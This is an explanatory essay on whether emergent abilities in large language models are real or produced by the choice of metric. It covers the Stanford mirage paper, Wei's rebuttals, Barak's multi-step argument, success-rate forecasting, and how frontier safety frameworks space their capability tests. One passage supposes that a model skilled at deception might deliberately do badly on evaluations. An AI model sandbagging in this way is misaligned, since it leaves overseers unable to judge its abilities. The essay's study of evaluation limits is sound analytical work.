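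They then generated more problems to measure accuracy more finely. All four models scored above chance, and exact match fell approximately geometrically as the target grew longer. That decline matters more than the smooth curves, because almost any metric with partial credit will look smoother than exact match, while a geometric decline with length is a specific prediction of p^L that could easily have failed. The above-chance scores also bear on the 2022 definition, which says that smaller models lack an emergent ability. On at least these two tasks, the small models had a little of the ability, and the earlier tests were too coarse to detect it.

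The evidence for smoothness in scale is weaker. It comes from only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. Rogers and Luccioni's complaint about the gaps in the 2022 plots applies equally to a claim that performance climbs steadily. The four models did not include the family's 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which Wei and colleagues reported that three-digit addition emerged.

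The formula counts tokens, while the tests vary the number of digits. These counts are equal only if the tokenizer gives each digit its own token. Singh and Strouse (2024) report in *Tokenization counts* that the LLaMA and PaLM tokenizers do this, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every one-, two- and three-digit number. For those two models, a four-digit sum is two tokens long.

How the digits are grouped can also change accuracy. Singh and Strouse put commas into the numbers, which made the tokenizer group digits from the right, as people do, instead of from the left. GPT-3.5's accuracy on their addition problems rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. So a change in formatting alone can greatly change the probability of a correct token, which the argument treats as a smooth function of scale.

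### Thirty-nine metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models in the 2022 survey, so for their second test they reanalyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if emergent abilities belong to models and tasks, a task that shows one should show it under every reasonable metric, but if the abilities come from the scoring, they should cluster under a few metrics.

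Reported emergent abilities cluster under a few metrics. Schaeffer's group computed BIG-Bench's breakthroughness measure, which it called the "emergence score", for every combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's tasks list as preferred showed any possible emergence. The BIG-Bench entries in Wei's hand-made list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, fall under 4 metrics, and more than 92% of them use multiple-choice grade or exact match.

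The 92% share is hard to interpret without knowing how often evaluators used these two metrics. If they scored nine tenths of all tasks with them, nine tenths of emergent abilities would appear under them even if the scoring had no effect. Many of the 39 metrics are also specialized. Several measure gender bias, for instance, and nobody would use them on arithmetic. The researchers partly answer this worry by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, so emergence could have appeared under the others. The 92% is suggestive, but the comparisons within a single task are stronger evidence.

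The reanalysis also addresses the 2022 survey's argument from three tasks on which performance jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. The Stanford paper's appendix shows that scores on two of the standard partial-credit metrics can themselves change abruptly. ROUGE-L-Sum is based on the longest sequences that an output shares with reference texts, and in simulations it fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so a three-word output that matches its reference perfectly scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. A jump under either metric is therefore weaker evidence of a jump in the model than it seemed.

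The direct comparison used LaMDA, whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. The researchers picked tasks on which LaMDA shows an emergent ability under multiple-choice grade. When they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, the emergence disappeared.

The smooth Brier curve shows that the probabilities moved before the rankings did, but not that they moved in the right direction, because hedging lowers the Brier score just as it lowers the loss. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no questions, the confident small model has an average Brier score of 0.49, counting only the term for the correct option, while the larger model that gives every option a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.25. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of such hedging on three of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. A smooth Brier curve could therefore come from models that learn nothing about the answers at several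 sizes and start to learn only at larger ones.

### Making jumps on purpose

The third test tried to create abrupt jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any, as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew. If the metric can create a jump, scoring these models as harshly as language researchers score text should produce one. Miranda described this as an intervention that went from soft metrics to hard ones, whereas the earlier tests had gone from hard to soft.

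The vision experiments in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" begin with autoencoders, small networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. The networks had a single hidden layer and were trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. As the narrow layer widened, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The paper then defines a new score, the share of test images whose squared error is below a cutoff c. With c at values such as 0.003 or 0.004, networks up to a certain size scored about zero and larger ones improved abruptly. This curve resembles the one BIG-Bench published for a task about the periodic table.

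The other two experiments used the logic of exact match. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot, and gave credit only if the model classified every image in a sequence of up to five correctly. They did the same with LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on handwritten digits. Ordinary accuracy rose with model size in the usual way, but the all-correct score made an ability appear to emerge, especially when the researchers plotted only a few model sizes. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If accuracy on single images rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the chance of classifying five in a row correctly rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%.

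These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a curve like the published ones when the models improve steadily, but they can't show that the published curves arose that way. The autoencoder result also held only for particular choices of the cutoff c, as expected, since a sharp jump requires most images to pass the cutoff at around the same network size.

### Where the premises are weak

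The paper assumes that tokens are independent. It acknowledges in a footnote that this is untrue, but justifies the assumption by noting that the results match the published curves qualitatively. Its appendix also describes a constant error rate per token as "empirically false". Suppose a model answers half of all five-digit problems perfectly and gets every digit wrong on the other half. Its per-digit accuracy p is 0.5 and its average edit distance is 2.5, as the formula gives, but its exact match is 50%, whereas p^5 gives 3%. When errors cluster in the same answers, exact match stays close to p, and the flat stretch that the argument depends on shrinks or disappears.

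*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors cluster in ordinary text. It disputes a well-known argument, based on the same independence formula, that long outputs are hopeless because a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token output fully correct only 37% of the time. Drawing on other groups' measurements, the paper proposes that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens are hard decisions that carry most of the risk, while the rest become easier as the context grows. Nobody has yet measured all the quantities in this model together on one benchmark. The model also concerns long prose, where most words follow from the ones before, whereas nearly every digit in the answer to a sum is a decision. The geometric decline in the GPT-3 tests suggests that the independence formula was close enough for sums, but there is much less reason to trust it for a paragraph of reasoning.

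Part of the argument holds even if the tokens aren't independent. When the evaluator samples the answer, as in the 15 + 23 example, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the exact probability of the answer, whatever the dependencies between them. For a single problem, the expected exact-match score therefore equals exp(−total loss on the answer). The formula can fail when applied to the average loss over several problems. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on one problem and 0.0001 on another, its expected score is 45%, while the formula gives about 1%. In this setting, the expected score can't be lower than the formula's value but can be much higher, so the average loss on a test doesn't determine the score.

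The premise that the loss falls smoothly deserves more attention than it usually gets. Slides for a Stanford reading group in March 2026 end their discussion of the paper with a reminder that the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law. The scaling laws of 2020 describe the loss on ordinary text, but the formula uses the loss on the answers to particular questions. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion. By the formula, the total loss on the answer must have fallen from about 2.5 to about 0.22, an 11-fold drop while the model grew 13-fold. Over the same growth, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted implies that the loss on ordinary text falls by 18%. Henighan and colleagues' steeper exponent for mathematics problems implies that the reducible part of the loss falls by about a third.

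An 11-fold drop can still be smooth, and the calculation is rough, because taking the most probable token at each step makes the rise sharper than the formula predicts. Even so, something about addition improved much faster in that range than the model's general ability to predict text. The metric explains why evaluators saw so little improvement below 13 billion parameters, but not why the improvement was so fast above that size. Measuring the loss on the arithmetic answers would have addressed this question, but the experiments didn't do so.

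The rescoring was also limited in coverage. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, so the Stanford researchers could use only what others had published about them. Of the 137 entries on Wei's list, 42 are BIG-Bench tasks that emerged with PaLM and 51 are MMLU subjects that emerged with Chinchilla. They could not rescore these entries, which make up about two thirds of the list. LaMDA is credited with 8 entries. The researchers rescored model outputs on two arithmetic tasks for one model family and a selection of multiple-choice tasks for another.

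Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that some emergent abilities may be flukes, because researchers looked at so many curves. They multiply at least 220 tasks by about 40 metrics and about 10 model families and get roughly 10⁶ combinations, but the product is 88,000, or about 10⁵. The real number is lower still, since 40 is about the number of metrics in the whole benchmark and most of them suit only a few tasks. The general warning is fair, but chance should scatter emergent abilities over the metrics in proportion to their use, and the paper's main finding is that nearly all of them appear under two metrics. If the scoring explanation is right, few emergent abilities are left that chance could explain.

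### What the Stanford group concluded

The paper's claim about metrics became weaker between versions. The spring 2023 preprint says that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the December NeurIPS version says that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that the paper does not claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. The authors also concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgment may itself have thresholds, though they knew of no study that had measured this.

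The published version also allows for rival explanations. Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the scaling law itself breaks at some size, so improvement really does speed up there. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language consists of many discrete skills, and that a task becomes possible once a network is large enough to have learned all the skills the task requires. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might appear abruptly for reasons like these, while the apparent jumps in others are due to the metric.

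Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* handled multistep tasks well, but that the literature still shows jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites later studies, including one by Du and colleagues from 2024, that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples, or in a model's internal representations during training.

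The paper won one of the two main-track outstanding paper awards at NeurIPS 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). Coverage dropped the paper's qualifications. Stanford HAI's article said that the abilities "are a mirage" and that people need not worry about stumbling onto human-level AI. Wired reprinted Quanta's more balanced report under the title *Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2024).

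## Abilities that are all-or-nothing

The Stanford experiments showed that changing the metric can turn a sudden jump in measured performance into a gradual rise, but they didn't settle which curve describes the ability people care about. In his 2023 blog post, Wei argued that for many tasks it is the curve with the jump. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has given a reason to think such tasks are common.

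### Targets and surrogates

A target metric measures what evaluators want to know about an ability. A surrogate metric is another score, usually a smoother one, that they use to track or forecast the target. The same score can be a target for one task and a surrogate for another. Edit distance is a reasonable target for a program that corrects typing errors, because each mistake it misses takes the user about the same small effort to fix, but it is at best a surrogate for a program that adds numbers.

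Wei argues for all-or-nothing scoring with the sum 15 + 23. Someone who asks ChatGPT for this sum wants 38 and nothing else. Wei grants that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he thinks that credit for 37 doesn't help test the ability to add, and that any rule for giving it would be arbitrary.

The choice between soft metrics can be arbitrary. If the correct sum is 38, edit distance ranks 88 above 41, because 88 has one wrong digit and 41 has two. One of the 39 BIG-Bench metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed instead accepts any number within a relative error of 0.1, here 34.2 to 41.8, so it accepts 41 and rejects 88. To choose between the two metrics, an evaluator would have to know what the wrong answers are useful for, and for most sums wrong answers have no use.

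Wei also worries that benchmarks act as an "optimization function" for researchers, who try to raise whatever score everyone reports. If the standard arithmetic test gave partial credit, a laboratory could climb the rankings by making its model's wrong answers closer to the right ones, without giving users any more correct answers.

He writes that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it let researchers predict a more important metric, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any surrogate could predict exact match or multiple-choice grade. The falling losses in the 2022 survey had not made this possible. He describes the experiment that would settle the matter, in which researchers take the accuracy and loss of several small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, and convert that loss into an exact-match score. Other groups, including Hu and colleagues, have since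 run versions of it.

Much of the disagreement arises because Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether the models change abruptly, while Wei asks whether the jump in the score matters. A customer who pays for correct sums gets almost nothing over a long range of scale and then a great deal, even if the probability of getting each digit right rises steadily. Wei's point about 38 is a good argument that the jump matters, but it gives no reason to think the model changed suddenly.

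### Jumps that survive softer scoring

Wei points to cases in which a softer metric leaves the jump in place. One is a BIG-Bench task on the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols that dictionaries use to show pronunciation. The loss on the correct answers has a large kink in its trend, which Wei considers hard to predict. On another task, modified arithmetic, he finds the loss only slightly smoother than the accuracy.

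The kink in the loss is his best evidence, because the Stanford argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly, and a scoring rule applied afterwards cannot change the loss. Wide gaps between model sizes are also less likely than usual to explain the kink, since the survey measured these losses on LaMDA models, each roughly twice the size of the one before. However, this evidence comes from only one task in one model family.

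Wei's other evidence, a set of BIG-Bench metrics that award partial credit and still rise sharply at the same scale, is weaker because some metrics of this kind can change abruptly by themselves. The shared scale adds little independent confirmation, because when a model family has only a handful of sizes, any two curves that rise between the same pair of neighboring models will seem to jump at the same point.

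On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Wei doubts that changing the metric would make these curves smooth or predictable, and the Stanford formula gives his view some support. Exact match, p^L, rises whenever p rises, so a fall in exact match implies that the model's probability for the correct tokens fell too. Within this formula, changing the metric can make a curve steeper or flatter but can't reverse its direction. A smoother score might make the turn more gradual, but anyone extrapolating from the declining part would still have forecast further decline when performance in fact improved.

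Some critics attributed the spike to the graphs' logarithmic horizontal axis rather than to the metrics, and said it would vanish on a linear one. Wei redrew one of the survey's plots with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. He also argues, correctly it seems, that a logarithmic axis matches the choices developers face, because they increase size by multiplying, as with PaLM's 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

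His answer to critics who wanted a different vertical axis is less convincing. He suggests plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale, because accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm, and reports that the curve keeps its shape. But the error rate hides early progress. If a model's success rate rises about 400-fold, from 0.0006% to 0.25%, its error rate falls only from 99.9994% to 99.75%, which is too small a change to see on a logarithmic plot.

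### The hurdle and the chain

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak explains how both camps can be right. He gives the example of an athlete training to jump over a one-meter hurdle. Her jump height increases gradually with practice, but her probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Suppose a jumper's average jump rises from 80 to 120 centimeters in steps of 10, and her individual jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimeters. Her chances of clearing a 100-centimeter hurdle are then 0.003%, 2%, 50%, 98% and almost 100%. Although each step adds the same height, nearly all of the change in her chances comes between 90 and 110 centimeters.

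The hurdle curve is real, since a race depends on clearing hurdles. Height is still an excellent surrogate, because her coach can measure it and knows how high the bar is. The coach could therefore forecast, months ahead, roughly when she will start to clear the bar.

Barak argues that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several things right together. A model that writes out a long chain of thought has to solve one subproblem after another, and a single mistake can send it completely off track. If it gets each of k steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. This is the same calculation that Schaeffer and colleagues apply to tokens, with steps in the work, such as lines of a proof, in place of tokens.

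| Error rate per step | Success on 1 step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 17% | 0.02% |
| 8% | 92% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 92% to 98% is a small improvement when steps are graded individually, but it takes the model from almost never completing a 50-step proof to completing one more than a third of the time. To have an even chance of completing a task with k steps, a model needs an error rate of roughly 0.69/k per step, which is about 7% for 10 steps, 1.4% for 50 and 0.07% for 1,000. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time.

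The table assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that corrected half of its errors would in effect move down one row, so with a 4% error rate per step it would finish 36% of the 50-step tasks instead of 13%. An agent that runs its own code and corrects what fails does something like this. Correcting errors makes long tasks possible sooner, but the curve for the whole task remains much steeper than the curve for one step.

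Barak's last point is the most serious problem for forecasting with a surrogate measure. He writes that for many real tasks, we may not know how to break the task into simpler components whose progress we can predict, especially before anyone has solved it. An unproved theorem, for example, has no obvious measure of partial progress. So researchers might predict a large model's loss perfectly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute will not.

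### Which thresholds are real

Wei's reply depends on the claim that the hard metric is what we ultimately want to measure, which is more plausible for some of the disputed metrics than for others. We can check the claim for a given metric by asking whether anything outside the test changes at the point where the score changes.

Exact match is an appropriate metric when a nearly correct answer is useless. An accountant can't use 37 if the correct sum is 38, a password with one wrong character fails, and a computer rejects a proof that contains an error. Schaeffer complained to Stanford HAI that exact match treats an answer that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion, and called metrics like this "very harsh judges", but that harshness is appropriate for tasks like these.

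Exact match still only approximates correctness. It compares strings, so if the reference answer is "38", a model that replies "The answer is 38" scores zero, although any reader would accept the reply. Translations and summaries have many good versions, so matching one particular string is neither a sensible goal nor a good proxy for quality.

Multiple-choice grade is less often what we want to measure. It is the right target if somebody will act only on the model's top choice, as when software forwards each customer's message to one of four departments. Most users never give a model four options, and when they do, the probabilities behind the choice are often useful too. Wei's charge of arbitrariness mostly fails for the Brier score, which measures those probabilities and is better justified than most partial-credit schemes for arithmetic. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means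 that forecasters get the best average score only by stating the probabilities they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, stating 70% earns an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% earns 0.30 and stating 50% earns 0.25.

The grade can also exaggerate what a user gains. In the example of Australia's capital, swapping the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra raises the grade from 0 to 1. If the model sampled its answer according to those probabilities, it would name Canberra 40% of the time instead of 35%. On a single question, most of the jump therefore comes from the evaluator's rule of always taking the top option. The Brier score isn't the right measure of the user's gain either, since a model can improve it by hedging.

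The image-reconstruction cutoff, which Schaeffer and colleagues picked to produce a jump, fails the check completely. Nobody would find an image with an error of 0.0029 useful but one with an error of 0.0031 useless, and a different cutoff would put the jump at a different network size. If a barcode scanner could read only images with errors below 0.003, the same cutoff would be a real requirement, and the jump would matter to the scanner's owner.

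People's preferences can also supply a threshold, as the Stanford group conceded. Researchers could look for one by asking people to rate outputs from models of increasing size. If readers found translations useless until the error rate dropped below some level and useful soon afterwards, the sudden rise in usefulness would reflect readers' judgments, and a cutoff at that level would not be arbitrary. The Stanford paper advises evaluators to treat the task and the metric as separate choices, and to expect to need a lot of data if they prefer a hard metric. This advice fits Wei's position better than the paper's title suggests.

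### Does gradual progress give warning?

An open letter in March 2023, signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI presented the mirage paper as a reason to drop this safety concern. In its account, Schaeffer said that artificial general intelligence might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

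In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares exact match to a combination lock, which opens only when every digit is right, so it can hide gradual improvement. He expects the ability to deceive people to grow gradually too. As an example, he describes his children, aged five and three, whose plot to mislead him at hide-and-seek failed because he could hear them whispering.

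Some past cases support Ng's view. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public, but it followed years of gradual improvement in Go programs. Many researchers saw the promise of GPT-3 long before ChatGPT made it famous. Ng is confident that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" if developers keep monitoring their systems and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to provoke harmful behavior).

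The Stanford data are another good argument for the optimists, because anyone who ran enough tests on GPT-3's smaller models could have found traces of arithmetic ability and taken them as a warning.

But smooth progress gives warning only if somebody measures the improving quantity, precisely enough to detect it when it is small, and knows how much of it is dangerous. The optimists' examples meet these conditions unusually well. Go programs, for instance, had been playing rated opponents for years, and the world champion's level was the obvious threshold.

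Dangerous abilities are often more like Barak's 50-step task. A model with an 8% error rate per step would complete a 50-step computer break-in 1.5% of the time. If evaluators ran 20 attempts because long tests are expensive, there would be a 73% chance that all of them failed. They would need about 190 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. If the error rate halved with every tenfold increase in scale, a model six times larger would have an error rate of about 4.7% and succeed 9% of the time. An attacker who could retry freely would then get in after 11 tries on average.

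Evaluators who scored the individual steps would see the progress from 92% to 95%. To be alarmed by it, they would need to know what the steps are and that the break-in takes about 50 of them, which Barak says people may not know in advance. They would also have to think of testing for break-ins. Wei notes that nobody has tested models on every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of abilities that have already appeared.

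Deception is particularly hard to measure. A three-year-old who can't hide his smile is easy to test, but a model that is good at deceiving might do badly on the test on purpose. The smooth curve would then flatten just when measuring the ability mattered.

### How developers space their tests

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it will test its strongest models for and what safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. Any such framework leaves gaps between tests, and setting their length means guessing how fast an ability can grow.

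Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used both time and compute. It required tests every three months and called for a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

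In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review in October 2024 found that the company hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques also couldn't give confident predictions of one, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic explicitly assumed gradual change when it judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushed testing does a worse job of drawing out what a model can do.

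Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, relies mainly on scheduled reports. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For models used only internally, it allows itself 30 days after deciding that one poses significantly greater risks. The company concedes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so the threshold is uncertain as well as the size of the jump in ability.

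Other developers tie their tests to events. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach the critical level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. This approach suits steady or gradually accelerating progress, but works less well for an ability that goes from undetectable to dangerous between two assessments. Google decides whether a new version needs closer study partly from its size and its performance on general benchmarks, and a sharp rise on one narrow task might barely change the benchmark results.

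Spacing tests by compute has become harder to defend for another reason. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Testing after every sixfold increase in training compute would miss such improvements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also avoids a single interval. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points during development and a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

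OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the most explicit about the limits of the tests. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its automated tests measure proxies, and they can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company therefore adds safety margins, and says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This policy doesn't assume that abilities grow gradually, but it does need tests sensitive enough for a low score to be good evidence that a model is below the threshold.

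In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. This warning came before release, but too late for the safeguards to be ready. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and extended monitoring to training runs it had not been watching. It also postponed its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones, which will help only if the findings hold at large scale.

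Developers now write about sudden change more openly than they did in 2024. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. By late 2026 both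 companies were pausing to gain some of the time that Ng had expected gradual progress to provide.

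## Emergence as unpredictability

Gradual progress gives developers time to prepare only if they can tell where it is heading. The mirage paper mostly responded to the claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities by showing that their performance curves are smooth under other metrics. But evaluators can see that a curve is smooth only after measuring all its points, and forecasters have only the early ones.

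Two hypothetical quantities, measured at eight successive model sizes, both grow smoothly. The first doubles each time, giving 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The second follows an S-curve that levels off at 100, giving 0.99, 1.96, 3.85, 7.4, 13.8, 24, 39 and 56. They differ by at most 4% at the first three sizes, which is less than the noise in most benchmarks, but at the eighth size the first is more than twice the second.

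Researchers have had this disagreement over real data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and forecast that within five years AI systems would automate many tasks that take people a month. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. Growth has sped up since then, so the S-curve now looks less likely to be right, but the data both groups had were not enough to show which forecast was better.

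Whether an ability is predictable therefore depends on the forecasting method and the earlier measurements it uses. If smaller models all score zero on exact match, extrapolating from their scores predicts zero for a larger model too, as the 2022 survey said. Since 2023, several groups have looked for a better method.

### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric gives forecasters too little information about the target metric, the exact-match score that evaluators care about. They kept that score as the target and measured it at a finer resolution. In their method, PassUntil, the evaluator samples answers to a question one at a time, checks each one, and stops once r of them have passed. If that took K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 2 and K = 400, the estimate is 0.5%.

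The researchers set r at 1 or 2 and capped K, usually at 100,000, so that the procedure stops even on questions the model has almost no chance of answering. It uses little computation on easy questions and a lot on hard ones. It also counts every correct answer, however the model words it, whereas the log-probability of a single reference answer covers only one wording. A "pass" can be defined by any check that a computer can run, such as whether a program passes its tests.

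PassUntil gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable, but this estimate is too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because a lucky early pass produces a very high estimate. The researchers compare their forecasts with a large model's success rate measured in the same way, so part of this error should cancel.

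Their law for tasks starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the loss on token i of the answer is cᵢN^−α plus a floor, where N is the number of parameters. As in the Stanford group's formula, the chance of a fully correct answer is e raised to minus the total loss on its tokens. If the floors are zero, the success rate PU is

PU ≈ exp(−cN^−α), where c is the sum of the cᵢ.

Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

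log(−log PU) ≈ log c − α log N.

On a plot of log(−log PU) against log N, the points should therefore fall on a straight line with slope −α, which a forecaster can extend to make predictions. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than any other, that a strong enough model would answer correctly with probability 1, and that the loss on every token falls with the same exponent.

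Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with a billion parameters succeeds once in 100. The negative logarithms of these success rates are 11.5 and 4.6, so the value shrinks by a factor of 2.5 when size increases tenfold. If that trend continues, the success rate will be 16% at 10 billion parameters, 48% at 100 billion and 74% at a trillion. An evaluator using a 100-question test would probably see about 0, 1, 16, 48 and 74 correct answers, and would have no trend to extrapolate until the jump was under way.

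### A forecast made before training

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on computer code alone and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. The models ranged from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with similar network proportions and about 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the performance of the largest.

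They used three tasks. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test written for it. Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task often cited as emergent, asks for the film that a string of emojis describes. The researchers removed films whose titles are common words, because small models guessed those by chance and their success had little to do with scale. Date Understanding asks questions such as what date tomorrow will be.

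They made each forecast in two ways. The dataset-level method averages the success rates over all questions and fits one line to the averages. The instance-level method fits a line for each question and averages the resulting forecasts.

| Test (model series) | Actual success rate | Dataset-level forecast | Instance-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (+9%) | 0.05987 (−0.05%) |
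| HumanEval (mixed) | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (+21%) | 0.04402 (+3%) |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (+9%) | 0.00352 (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (−9%) | 0.003112 (+19%) |

Predicting performance on each question separately usually helps because questions improve at different speeds. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard one, it was zero in the three smallest models and reached 0.8% in a larger one. Easy problems dominate the average, so once their success rates approach 100%, the average no longer shows how success on the hard ones will change.

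Some hard problems had too few successes to fit a line. For these, the researchers extrapolated the loss on the reference answer to the larger model, then converted it into a success rate using the relation between loss and success they had found on easier problems. This is close to the experiment Wei had asked for. The loss alone would not have been enough, because the success rate that corresponds to a loss of 1.0, for example, has to be measured for each task.

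The 0.05% figure, which the paper puts in its abstract, is partly luck. The same method on the same benchmark missed by 3% in the other series, and on Emoji Movie it missed by 19%, worse than the cruder fit. More important, the forecasts extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the next largest, which took about 2.5 times the compute. None of them covered a jump in accuracy. At 0.26% accuracy, the largest model would on average get about 0.1 of the 41 Emoji Movie questions right if it answered each one once, so a conventional test would still have shown no improvement. The experiment is good evidence that models improve steadily even while conventional scores stay flat, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have used that improvement to forecast 50% accuracy on a model a hundred times larger.

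In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with far less compute, less than a ten-thousandth as much by Hu and colleagues' account. OpenAI didn't publish the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Tasks that bend away from the line

Hu and colleagues then tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt, using patterns that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. In one task, the examples turn 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!. In another, the minus sign means plus, so 10 − 10 = 20. On five of the eight tasks, the curve of log(−log PU) against log N sloped downward more steeply as the models grew, so the larger models did better than a straight line through the smaller models' results would predict. They call this accelerated emergence,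 and define it as a concave curve on these axes.

In the worked example above, the forecast from the line was 16% at 10 billion parameters. If the improvement factor had risen from 2.5 to 4 at that point, the true figure would be 32%, and if it had fallen to 1.5, the figure would be 5%. All three outcomes fit the same two measurements and lie on smooth curves.

The evidence for acceleration is limited. Each task had only 20 questions, and each curve had at most seven points. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve. The researchers describe most of the curves as somewhat uneven, and only performance on the date task improved very smoothly from the start.

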